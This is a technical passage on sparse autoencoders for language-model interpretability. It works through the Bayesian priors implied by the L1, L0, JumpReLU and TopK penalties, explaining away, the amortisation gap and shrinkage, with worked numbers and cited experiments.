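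Splitting one such axis into two non-negative latents has little effect on the codes. Suppose that the dictionary contains both $d$ and $-d$. If both latents were active, lowering them by the same amount would leave the reconstruction unchanged and reduce the L1 penalty, so the MAP code never uses both. The penalty is then the same as for one signed latent. The split takes up two latents instead of one, but it allows the two poles to have different firing rates and typical strengths, which the usual symmetric prior on a signed latent makes equal. However, a non-negative prior that treats latents as independent wrongly gives some probability to both poles being present at once.

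To test signed codes, Zhu and colleagues removed the non-negativity constraint from TopK. The proximal operator then keeps the $k$ values that are largest in absolute size, with their signs, and they call this activation function AbsTopK. They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on four language models, with $k$ at about a tenth of the activation dimension. In one test, they steered two of the models by fixing a latent at a chosen value, and measured resistance to harmful requests on HarmBench and general knowledge on MMLU. They also compared difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation difference between labelled examples of a concept and its opposite. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the HarmBench score, and higher is better for both.

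| Model and layer | No steering | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma2-2B, 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

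AbsTopK beats both non-negative autoencoders throughout this table, though on HarmBench it leads the better of them by only 0.4 to 2.2 points, and the table has no error bars. In a wider set of tests, covering six measures at eight model layers, AbsTopK has the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, ties in one and loses seven, four of them on unlearning or probing. It leads most consistently on two measures of how selectively switching off latents removes a concept. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) omits both measures from its own evaluation because an audit had cast doubt on their reliability.

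Wieciech and colleagues tested the dictionary-space argument more directly. They compared a signed autoencoder with 16,384 latents to a non-negative gated one with 32,768, on three kinds of activation in each of two language models. At 64 active latents per input, the share of variance explained differed by at most 0.022 in either direction. The gain in efficiency is less than twofold, because many latents in the larger autoencoder never fired. On one layer of Pythia-1B, at settings where both autoencoders preserved the language model's predictions equally well, 73% of the gated autoencoder's latents were dead, which left about 8,800 in use, compared with about 16,300 in the signed one.

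In an audit, judges looked at the two sides of signed latents without knowing which method had produced them, and could rarely name an opposition between the sides. Signed latents did work in both directions in intervention experiments, but the audit gives little support to the idea that most of them correspond to a cause with two meaningful poles. A signed latent may instead store two unrelated causes that seldom occur together.

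### One pass cannot explain away

The first proximal step is exact when the dictionary directions have length 1 and are all perpendicular. The squared error then equals $\|D^\top(x-b) - z\|^2$ plus a term without $z$, so the proximal operator solves the whole problem at once. An autoencoder with more latents than activation dimensions can't have such a dictionary. Some directions overlap, and a cause along one of them also raises the projections onto its neighbours. (Exactly opposite non-negative latents are a harmless exception, since only one of their projections can be positive.)

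For example, two latents have unit directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ with cosine 0.6. The noise has standard deviation 1, the offset $b$ is zero, and both latents have an exponential prior with mean 5, so $\beta = 0.2$. Only the first cause is present, with value 5, and the noise is zero on this input, so $x = 5d_1$. The projections of $x$ are 5 onto $d_1$ and $0.6 \times 5 = 3$ onto $d_2$. A single proximal step subtracts 0.2 from each and switches on both latents.

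| Code | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Half the squared error | L1 penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.60 | 1.52 | 5.12 |
| MAP | 4.8 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With the first latent at 4.8, the unexplained part of $x$ is only $0.2d_1$. Its projection onto $d_2$ is 0.12, less than the penalty of 0.2 per unit, so the second latent stays at zero. This is called explaining away, because the projection of 3 looked like good evidence for the second cause until the first cause accounted for it. A single pass cannot do this because it thresholds each projection without taking into account what the other latents will explain. Further steps correct the mistake. The second step gives $(3.12, 0)$, which is too low because both latents in the first code accounted for the same part of $x$, and the ninth reaches $(4.8, 0)$.

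Other penalties have the same problem. With an L0 penalty of 2 per active latent, the JumpReLU threshold is 2 and the single pass returns $(5, 3)$, while the MAP code is $(5, 0)$. TopK with $k = 2$ also returns $(5, 3)$, although one latent alone would reconstruct $x$ perfectly.

A trained encoder's weights need not equal $D^\top$. For the second latent, they could be $(d_2 - 0.6d_1)/0.64$, which is perpendicular to $d_1$. The first cause would then contribute nothing to the second latent, while the second cause would still contribute its full value. So with two latents, training can build explaining away into the linear map, but with more latents than dimensions, it can't do this for every pair.

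### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the loss in code quality from using a trained encoder instead of solving for each input's code separately. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap can't be zero for an encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU. They assume that there are more causes than activation dimensions ($M > n$), that at most $K$ causes are present at once, where $K \geq 2$, and that the dictionary satisfies a standard condition under which a better method could recover every code.

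Suppose the encoder did recover every code. Latent $i$ would need the right value both when cause $i$ is present alone and when cause $j$ is also present. Because the map is linear, the input to latent $i$ is the sum of what the two causes contribute, so cause $j$ must contribute zero. The same holds for every pair, so the matrix that maps causes to latent inputs would be diagonal with rank $M$. But the causes reach the encoder through an activation vector with $n$ dimensions, which limits the rank to $n < M$. The same contradiction arises with JumpReLU and TopK, since they leave the values of active latents unchanged.

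This is a worst-case result. It requires exact values for every sparse code, however rare the combination of causes, and does not quantify the error. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is compatible with earlier theorems in which a single-pass encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes if its weights start close to the true dictionary.

Their experiments indicate how large the gap might be. Most used 16 causes in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time and scored codes by their mean correlation with the true codes.

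- When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. With 1,000 causes in 200 dimensions, the difference was slightly larger.
- When they fixed the dictionary at the true one, the hidden-layer encoder scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one. Solving for each code, starting from the autoencoder's own answer, scored highest.
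- When the methods had to learn both dictionary and codes, sparse coding, which solves for each input throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the others on the codes. The three methods that trained an encoder finished close together.

The first comparison isolates the encoder best because it involves neither a penalty nor a dictionary. It also fits a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites, that learning to predict already solved codes required a specialised recurrent network. The true values in O'Neill and colleagues' data were normally distributed, so half of them were negative, which may lower the scores of any encoder with a ReLU output. The causes were also independent, and the same number were present in each example, so the gap may differ in size for real activations.

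The team also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used the explanation to predict where the latent fires. The median F1 score was 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer, and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and a method that took 100 optimisation steps on each batch. The optimisation method should come closest to the MAP code, so the experiment doesn't show that closing the gap makes latents easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly, and it did have the highest reconstruction error of the three.

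### Separating the encoder from the prior

To separate the prior's errors from the encoder's, one can hold the trained dictionary fixed, solve for each input's code under the training penalty, and compare the result with the encoder's code. In the example with two latents, both codes put the first latent at 4.8 instead of 5, so the missing 0.2 comes from the prior. Only the encoder's single pass activates the second latent, so that error comes from the encoder. With an L0 penalty the comparison is less certain, because finding an exact solution requires a search over supports and a practical solver may miss it.

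*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a version of orthogonal matching pursuit, a method that selects latents by their projections and then refits their values by least squares. In one configuration, the sets of latents the two methods selected overlapped by about 82%, and refitting reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024. But this version selected all its latents in one pass, as the encoder does, so the comparison excludes most of what explaining away could change.

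The dictionary is harder to assign to either side, because training fits it to the codes that the encoder produces. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the dictionary and the encoder on synthetic data with between 50 and 10,000 causes. Given the true dictionary, FISTA, a fast iterative solver for L1 problems, recovered codes with a mean correlation of at least 0.95 at every size. Given dictionaries that autoencoders had learned, it did little better than the autoencoders' own encoders, because the learned directions were too far from the true ones for better inference to help.

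The encoder may still be at fault, since it took part in learning those directions. In a smaller problem, with 100 causes in 47 dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues also learned a dictionary with FISTA in the training loop. Its codes reached a correlation of about 0.98 after a thousand training examples, while the autoencoders' correlations remained much lower however much data they had. The L1 preference evidently didn't prevent FISTA from finding the right dictionary there, which suggests that the autoencoders' errors came from their training, including the single-pass encoder. With 5,000 causes, however, learning with FISTA also failed, with an average cosine of only about 0.25 between learned and true directions.

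A strange direction in a large autoencoder is therefore poor evidence about the autoencoder's prior. To attribute the direction to the prior, one would have to retrain with the same penalty and a better solver, and find the direction again.

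## L1 and the Laplace prior: always present, usually weak

The Laplace distribution with rate $\beta$ has the density $\tfrac{\beta}{2}e^{-\beta|z|}$, a sharp peak at zero with an exponential tail on each side. Its negative log is $\beta|z|$ plus a constant, which is the L1 penalty. For one latent with a direction of length 1, projection $s$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the objective is

$$F(z) = \frac{(s-z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \beta|z|.$$

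To the right of zero, the slope of $F$ is $(z-s)/\sigma^2 + \beta$, which vanishes at $z = s - \sigma^2\beta$. This point lies to the right of zero only if $s$ exceeds $\sigma^2\beta$. To the left of zero, the slope vanishes at $z = s + \sigma^2\beta$, and there $s$ has to be below $-\sigma^2\beta$. For every projection in between, $F$ falls towards zero from both sides, so the minimum sits at the kink. Together,

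$$\hat z = \mathrm{sign}(s)\,\max(|s| - \sigma^2\beta,\; 0).$$

This rule is soft thresholding. It sets weak projections to zero and pulls strong ones towards zero, and one number, $\sigma^2\beta$, controls both.

A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the Laplace prior that Lubana and colleagues list for the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty is a poor match for its latents. Independent Laplace draws for $M$ latents would all be non-negative with probability only $2^{-M}$. Dropping the negative half of the Laplace density and doubling the rest gives the exponential density $\beta e^{-\beta z}$ for $z \ge 0$. Both priors give the same best non-negative code, because the factor of 2 is constant. The choice matters for predictions made from the prior, since the exponential distribution has mean $1/\beta$ and the Laplace distribution has mean zero.

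The thresholding rule also loses its negative half, leaving the shifted ReLU that Zhu and colleagues derived. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) noted this equivalence and reported that the two activation functions produced nearly identical dictionaries.

### Zeros without a belief in absence

Under an exponential prior, the probability that a cause is exactly zero is zero, and no observation changes that. With noise of standard deviation 1, the posterior for one latent is a normal distribution with mean $s - \beta$ and standard deviation 1, truncated to values above zero. When $\beta = 0.2$ and the projection $s$ is zero, the MAP estimate is zero, but the posterior mean is 0.73 and the posterior probability of a value above 0.5 is 58%. For the cause in the running example, which is absent on 99% of inputs, the correct posterior mean at the same projection is 0.0016.

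The MAP estimate is zero only because this posterior peaks at the edge of the allowed range. Draws from it aren't sparse, as *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) also notes for regression.

### One parameter for rate and strength

An exponential prior has a single parameter, so it can make noticeable causes rare only by making causes weak in general. In the running example, the cause is present on 1% of inputs with an average magnitude of 5, so its average over all inputs, zeros included, is 0.05. The exponential distribution that best fits all these values has the same mean, so $\beta = 1/0.05 = 20$. With noise of standard deviation 1, the encoder then subtracts 20 from every projection, but the cause's true magnitude exceeds 20 on only about 1.8% of the inputs where it is present.

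One could also plausibly choose $\beta$ to match the prior mean to the cause's strength when it is present, or to set a threshold that separates signal from noise reasonably well.

| Basis for choosing $\beta$ | $\beta$ | Prior mean | Threshold and shrinkage | True magnitudes above the threshold | Latent active although the cause is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength when present | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 96% | 42% |
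| Threshold of three noise standard deviations | 3 | 0.33 | 3 | 55% | 0.13% |
| Average over all inputs | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.8% | Practically never |

The middle row is the only usable one, but its prior mean is more than six times the cause's true overall average and a fifteenth of its true strength. Under this prior, the chance of a value above 5 is about one in three million, while the cause produces such a value on about 1 input in 270. Every activation also comes out 3 too low.

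This shrinkage is easy to miss in a histogram. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so among magnitudes above 3, the excess over 3 also averages 5. If we ignore noise, the encoder's active values therefore have the same distribution as the full set of true magnitudes, even though each is 3 below its true magnitude.

### The posterior around a good MAP estimate

*Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* calls the full Laplace posterior useless and proves that it can lie far from the true coefficients even when the MAP estimate does well.

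Suppose there are 10,000 latents with perpendicular directions, the noise has standard deviation 1, and no cause is present. A standard choice of rate is $\beta = \sqrt{2\log 10{,}000}$, or about 4.3. A projection of pure noise rarely exceeds 4.3, so the MAP code correctly sets all latents to zero on more than nine inputs in ten. In a code drawn from the posterior, however, all 10,000 latents are positive, with typical values around 0.2. Each error is small, but together they put the drawn code about 31 away from the true code, as far as if ten latents were each wrong by 10.

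The theorem covers this case for a growing number of latents $M$. At the usual rate, the posterior puts almost no probability on codes within a distance of order $\sqrt{M/\log M}$ of the true all-zero code. When $K$ causes are present, the MAP estimate's error is only of order $\sqrt{K\log M}$. The paper attributes the MAP estimate's success to the geometry of the penalty and not to the Bayesian connection. *Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference in High-dimensional Regerssion* (2023) shows that tuning for the best posterior mode also makes the Laplace posterior's predictions of new data suboptimal.

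### Codes drawn from the prior

One can also test a prior by drawing codes from it and seeing whether they look sparse. Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011), in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, carried out this test mathematically. They call a vector compressible if a small fraction of its entries accounts for nearly all of its size. If a long vector has independent Laplace entries and one keeps only the largest fraction $\kappa$ of them, the share of the total squared magnitude that is lost approaches

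$$1 - \kappa\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\kappa} + \tfrac12\ln^2\tfrac{1}{\kappa}\right).$$

The magnitudes of exponential draws have the same distribution as those of Laplace draws, so the formula also holds for non-negative latents. The top 1% of entries account for 16% of the squared magnitude, and capturing 90% takes a third of all entries. By contrast, if all causes behaved like the one in the running example, about 1% of the entries would account for all of the squared magnitude.

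The rate $\beta$ doesn't appear in the formula. Raising it shrinks every entry by the same factor, which leaves the proportions unchanged. A stronger L1 penalty gives sparser MAP codes, but codes sampled from the corresponding prior get smaller without getting sparser.

These proportions explain the counterexample that Gribonval and Machart cited, in which least squares beats L1 when the ratio of measurements to unknowns is below about 15%. Gribonval and colleagues derived that figure for an idealised sparse method that is given the positions of the largest entries. Without that information, L1 itself overtook least squares only above about 65% in their simulations with 256 unknowns. For an autoencoder, a ratio of 65% would mean about 1.5 latents per activation dimension, far fewer than researchers use. The best general guarantees for L1 also give an error bound for Laplace vectors no better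 than the error from estimating every entry as zero.

According to the same paper, L1 works because the kink in the penalty produces zeros and because the unknowns are compressible. Compressibility depends on the tail of the unknowns' distribution, not on its shape near zero. If the distribution has infinite variance, a few entries dominate and L1 recovers long vectors almost perfectly from any fixed proportion of measurements. These results are for random measurements without noise. Still, if an L1 autoencoder recovers causes well, this is some evidence that the causes do not follow the Laplace prior attributed to L1.

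### Shrinkage in language-model autoencoders

Statisticians knew about shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of magnitudes, long before it was studied in autoencoders. Gao and colleagues trace its first description to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured it in a language model.

They began with a single cause that is either absent or present at strength $g$. Their loss averages the squared error over the $n$ activation dimensions and adds $c$ times the latent's value, so the best latent value is

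$$g - \frac{cn}{2}.$$

This is soft thresholding again, with $\lambda = cn$. The result doesn't depend on how often the cause fires, because the penalty and the error it causes arise on the same inputs. Wright and Sharkey trained autoencoders with 2,048 latents on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 activation dimensions, and used $c = 0.002$. By their formula, each active latent should lose about 0.51, and any cause weaker than that should vanish.

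The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activation vectors in layers 1 to 5, and 99.5% in layer 6. These ratios don't measure shrinkage alone, because causes missing from the dictionary also shorten the reconstruction.

To separate the two, Wright and Sharkey froze the encoder, so that the same latents fired on the same inputs, and trained a scaling factor for each latent without a sparsity penalty. This cut the squared error by 6% and reversed 16% of the rise in perplexity caused by replacing the language model's activations with reconstructions. When they also retrained the decoder, the figures were 9% and 24%. This suggests that most of the reconstruction error in these autoencoders had some other source, although rescaling can't completely undo soft thresholding, because no single factor can restore a subtracted amount at every activation level. If the encoder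 has subtracted 3, a reported value of 2 needs a factor of 2.5, while a reported value of 5 needs 1.6.

The simple theory predicts that each latent should regain the same amount on average, whatever its strength or firing rate. In one layer, the amount regained was almost unrelated to the logarithm of strength (a correlation of −0.08), as predicted. But its correlation with the logarithm of firing rate was 0.57, which means that frequent latents had lost more. Wright and Sharkey had expected frequency to matter only through noise in the encoder, which their correction did not change.

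The theory assumes that the latents don't interfere with one another. If a set of latents with directions $D_S$ is active, the L1 penalty lowers their values, relative to a least-squares fit on the same latents, by

$$\sigma^2\beta\,(D_S^\top D_S)^{-1}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For two latents with cosine $\rho$, each loses $\sigma^2\beta/(1+\rho)$. This is 0.63 times the usual amount at a cosine of 0.6 and 2.5 times at −0.6. So one prior with one rate can still produce unequal shrinkage. Whether overlap explains the effect of firing rate is an open question, since the experiment didn't measure it.

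Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that magnitudes accounted for a much larger share of the error, but in a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Bal kept the set of active latents fixed and refitted their magnitudes. The L1 autoencoder's magnitudes rose by 22.5%, which closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. The same procedure changed a TopK autoencoder's magnitudes by only −0.05%. The toy setting may exaggerate the role of shrinkage, because a dictionary of 128 directions has ample room for the 22 features that the network represents well.

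Bal's results also suggest that poor magnitudes and poor directions are partly separate problems. With roughly ten active latents per input, the L1 autoencoder's error was more than five times TopK's, but each learned directions that closely matched about 23% of the 22 features. With about four active latents, TopK matched all 22 and L1 matched 77%.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) lists retraining without the penalty and changing the penalty as two early responses to shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third, which applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that determines which latents are active.

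### Penalties that flatten out

With noise of standard deviation 1, a penalty subtracts from each active latent an amount equal to the penalty's slope at the latent's value. L1 has the same slope everywhere, so it subtracts the same amount from every active latent. A penalty that flattens out subtracts less from strong latents and corresponds to a prior with a heavier tail than the exponential distribution.

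Three such penalties are the square root, the logarithm and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that rises from zero and levels off at one. For non-negative latents, the first two correspond to the densities

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,e^{-\beta\sqrt z} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\beta - 1)(1+z)^{-\beta},$$

where the second requires $\beta > 1$. The table sets the strength of each penalty so that a latent switches on at a projection of 3.

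| Penalty | Implied density | Estimate at $s = 5$ | Estimate at $s = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3z$ | $3e^{-3z}$ | 2.00 | 7.00 |
| $2.83\sqrt z$ | $4e^{-2.83\sqrt z}$ | 4.32 | 9.54 |
| $3.68\log(1+z)$ | $2.68(1+z)^{-3.68}$ | 4.31 | 9.65 |
| $4.52\tanh z$ | None | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The drawback is that the objective can have two local minima, one at zero and one at a positive value. With the square root, for example, the best estimate jumps from 0 to 2 as the projection passes 3, and a solver that starts at zero may stay at zero.

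Heavier tails also come closer to the running example. The next table matches three priors so that each expects a value above 5 as often as the cause really produces one. (The logarithmic prior uses the penalty $3\log(1 + z/0.32)$.)

| | Value above 1 | Value above 5 | Value above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual cause | 1 in 120 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 5,500 |
| L1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 5 billion |
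| Square root | 1 in 7 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 340,000 |
| Logarithm | 1 in 17 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 4,000 |

The logarithmic prior gets the strong values about right, but it still gives values above 1 about seven times too much probability. None of the three priors gives any probability to a value of exactly zero, so each represents inputs without the cause as small positive values, some of which fall in the range between weak and strong.

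Gribonval and colleagues show that the square-root prior doesn't generate compressible vectors either, because its tail is thin enough that the fourth moment (the average fourth power) is finite. The logarithmic prior does generate them for $\beta$ up to 3, where its variance is infinite. The older penalty $\log(1+z^2)$, which *Representation Learning* calls a close cousin of L1, also generates compressible vectors for $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Gribonval and colleagues fitted the wavelet coefficients of natural images, which describe an image by position and scale, with a distribution of the logarithmic type and an exponent of about 2.7.

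Experiments with the square-root penalty support the prediction about shrinkage. On layer 3 of Pythia-70M, autoencoders with this penalty preserved the language model's predictions better than L1 autoencoders at most levels of L0, though L1 did better at around 15 active latents per token. The clearest gain was in the length of the reconstructions. The median active value rose from 0.28 to 0.43, perhaps partly because the penalty removes more of the weakest activations. Taking the square root twice, which flattens the penalty further, worked less well than taking it once.

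The tanh penalty has the form $\tfrac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$. Its slope is $A$ at zero and almost nothing for large $z$, so it shrinks barely active latents as L1 does but hardly shrinks strong ones. Like Olshausen and Field's $-e^{-z^2}$, it levels off, so it doesn't correspond to a proper prior on an unbounded range, because the unnormalized density never falls below $e^{-A/B}$. Capping the magnitudes would fix this, but the prior would then depend heavily on the cap, as with the L0 penalty. For the tanh penalty in the table, the flat part of the density holds about a third of the probability if the cap is 10 and about four fifths if it is 100.

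Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported preliminary experiments with this penalty. Autoencoders trained with it achieved a better trade-off between L0 and preserving the language model's predictions than L1 autoencoders did, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and couldn't remove them by varying $A$ and $B$ over a wide range.

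One possible explanation is that L1's penalty on magnitude, though a defect, also helped discourage frequent latents. L1 heavily penalizes a latent that is both frequent and strong, whereas tanh penalizes it no more per firing than a moderately active one. Anthropic considered a version of this idea but found that its simplest form didn't fit. If it were right, a strong enough tanh penalty would have eliminated the frequent latents, but it did not. In February 2024 the team set the tanh penalty aside without a firm explanation.

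Latents that fire often may not always be a failure. Another penalty that levels off, $z/(z+\epsilon)$ with a small constant $\epsilon$, also left some latents firing on more than 20% of tokens in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small. On a quick inspection they looked reasonably interpretable, and several tracked a token's position in the text. Training needed an extra term to keep latents from dying, but that term alone didn't account for the gain in sparsity, because an L1 penalty combined with the same term needed about twice as many active latents to reach a similar error.

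## L0, JumpReLU and the spike-and-slab prior: present or absent

However heavy its tail, an ordinary density gives no probability to a cause being exactly absent. The spike-and-slab prior does. For one latent, it is

$$p(z) = (1-\pi)\,\delta_0(z) + \pi\, g(z).$$

The spike $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero with probability $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the cause is present. The slab $g$ is a density over non-zero values, here the positive ones.

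Mitchell and Beauchamp proposed a prior of this kind in 1988 for deciding which variables belong in a regression. According to *Objective Bayesian Variable Selection* (2006), their version puts some probability at zero and spreads the rest uniformly over a bounded set. When all coefficients had the same prior, it affected the posterior only through the ratio of the spike's height to the slab's. Later statisticians changed both the spike and the slab. For example, *Variable Selection with Shrinking and Diffusing Priors* (2014) reports that George and McCulloch used a narrow Gaussian as the spike in 1993, so that "absent" meant close to zero instead of exactly zero.

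The cause in the running example follows a spike-and-slab distribution, with $\pi = 0.01$ and an exponential slab of mean 5. This prior has separate parameters for how often the cause is present and how strong it is when present, unlike the exponential prior behind L1.

### Hard thresholding

The JumpReLU threshold of $\sqrt{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the fixed inclusion cost of each active latent, assumed noise of variance 1. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, leaving a latent at zero costs $s^2/2\sigma^2$, so the latent switches on when

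$$s > \sigma\sqrt{2\eta},$$

and its value is then $s$, unchanged. This rule is hard thresholding. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 4.5$ the threshold is 3, so a projection of 2.9 becomes 0 and a projection of 3.1 stays at 3.1. An L1 penalty with the same threshold makes the same on-off decisions but would report 0.1 instead of 3.1.

In a full dictionary the exact solution is stricter than this. Once the support is fixed, the L0 penalty has no further influence, and least squares determines the values. Suppose that two latents are active and their directions have a positive cosine $\rho$. Dropping one of them and refitting the other raises the squared error by only $z^2(1-\rho^2)$, since the remaining latent can take over part of the contribution. A latent with value $z$ therefore stays active only if

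$$z > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

With $\eta = 4.5$, the value must be at least 3 when the directions are perpendicular, 3.75 at a cosine of 0.6, and 6.9 at a cosine of 0.9. So the best code rarely uses two nearly parallel latents at once, even though the prior treats them as independent. A JumpReLU encoder has a fixed threshold for each latent, so it can't raise the threshold when a neighbour is active.

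### The penalty fixes a ratio, not a rate

We cannot derive a firing rate from $\eta$ alone, because the loss specifies neither a probability for exact zero nor a finite width for the slab.

There is a further snag even when both are in place. The spike has a probability and the slab has a density, and these are different kinds of quantity. Any single non-zero value has probability zero, so on a strict comparison exact zero always wins. To get a sensible answer, one has to compare the spike with the slab's probability over a small range of values, and a natural choice is a range one noise standard deviation wide. With magnitudes measured in those units, switching on a latent with value $z$ costs

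$$\eta(z) = \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi\, g(z)}.$$

If the slab is flat, the penalty is the same for every $z$, as L0 requires. It depends on the rate and the slab's height only in combination. For $\sigma = 1$ and a rate of 1%, three conventions from the statistical literature on L0 give three different thresholds.

Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian $l_0$ Regularized Least Squares*, use the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, which writes each coefficient as a switch, on with probability $\pi$, times a strength drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. They look for the most probable combination of switches and strengths. A coefficient has a strength even when its switch is off, and its most probable strength is then zero. The Gaussian's peak height therefore appears in both cases and cancels. Switching a coefficient on adds a penalty of $\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$, plus a term $z^2/2\tau^2$ that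 vanishes as the slab widens. With $\pi = 0.01$, the first term gives $\eta = \ln 99 = 4.60$ and a threshold of 3.03.

Soussen and colleagues had made the same connection in *From Bernoulli-Gaussian deconvolution to sparse signal restoration* (2011), where L0-penalised least squares appears as a limiting case of the Bernoulli-Gaussian model. Polson and Sun's proposition also needs a rate below one half, since otherwise the penalty would reward active coefficients. (They put the hard threshold at the penalty weight $\lambda$ itself. With their half squared error it should be $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, as in Zhu and colleagues' lemma.)

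**The support first.** One can instead ask whether the cause is more likely present than absent, averaging over all the strengths it might have. Take a Gaussian slab with standard deviation 5. The projection then has variance 1 if the cause is absent and 26 if it is present, and the two cases are equally probable when

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{26}\right) = \ln 99 + \tfrac12 \ln 26.$$

This puts the threshold at 3.60, or 3.39 if the slab covers only positive values. The threshold now rises as the slab widens, to 4.13 at a standard deviation of 50 and 4.65 at 500, whereas under the first convention it would level off at 3.03.

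A uniform slab between 0 and 20 has a density of $1/20$, so $\eta = \ln(99 \times 20) = \ln 1980 = 7.59$ and the threshold is 3.90.

The next table applies the three thresholds to the running example, where the true rate is 1% in every row.

| Convention | $\eta$ | Threshold | Appearances of the cause that switch the latent on | Share of the latent's firings that are only noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
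| Joint MAP, very wide Gaussian slab | 4.60 | 3.03 | 56% | 18% |
| Support after averaging over a Gaussian slab | 6.47 | 3.60 | 50% | 3% |
| Joint MAP, uniform slab of width 20 | 7.59 | 3.90 | 47% | 1% |

In these cases, the latent fires on between 0.47% and 0.68% of inputs, not 1%, because it misses roughly half of the cause's appearances and firings caused by noise offset few of those misses.

The ambiguity is worse when inferring an unknown rate from a known penalty, which is the direction that matters for an autoencoder. A threshold of 3.6 implies a rate of 0.15% under the first convention, 1% under the second and 3% under the third. The assumed noise has an even larger effect, since $\eta$ is the squared threshold divided by $2\sigma^2$. If the noise standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1, the same threshold and uniform slab would imply a rate of about 16%.

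### Where the inclusion cost comes from

For the uniform slab, $\ln 1980$ is the sum of $\ln 99 = 4.60$, for the cause's rarity, and $\ln 20 = 3.00$, for the spread of its magnitudes. The first convention kept only the rarity part. *Sparsifying Parametric Models with $L_0$ Regularization* (Botteghi and Fasel, 2024) sets out a derivation that keeps only the magnitude part.

They study a network's weights rather than its codes, but the same algebra applies. Each weight has a gate that is open or closed, and a spike-and-slab prior covers both the gate and the value. The exact posterior is intractable, so they approximate it by minimising a bound, the variational free energy. One term in the bound measures how far the gate's probability departs from its prior rate, and another measures how much information an open gate's value carries. They assume the second term is $\lambda$ nats for every weight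 (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). They then drop the first term, which leaves a lower bound because that term can't be negative. The result is $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates, an L0 penalty that doesn't contain the prior rate. They point out that anyone who wants to specify that gates are open 10% of the time has to put the dropped term back.

So the same penalty can stand entirely for rarity or entirely for the spread of magnitudes, depending on the derivation.

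Polson and Sun's simulations show that the slab affects which variables are selected. They generated data from 100 strongly correlated variables, of which 10 had non-zero coefficients between 1 and 5 in size, and recovered the coefficients from 120 measurements with little noise. One method sampled the full spike-and-slab posterior with a prior rate of 0.5, five times the true rate. The sampler rarely selected a false variable, although by their own proposition a rate of 0.5 makes the L0 penalty zero, so every variable should enter the model. The sampler averages over the slab, and a wide slab makes weak evidence count against including a variable even when the prior rate doesn't favor exclusion.

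The L0 solution did about as well in the same trials, both at estimating coefficients and at avoiding false selections, while the lasso selected far too many variables. Polson and Sun computed the L0 solution with Single Best Replacement, an algorithm by Soussen and colleagues that starts with an empty support and at each step makes the single addition or removal that lowers the objective most. On a problem with 200 variables, it took 0.05 seconds, while sampling took nearly three minutes. Polson and Sun chose the penalty weight by cross-validation, so they didn't have to specify a rate or a slab for the L0 method. These results are encouraging for L0 as a fast substitute for the posterior, though the problems had more measurements than unknowns and a known dictionary.

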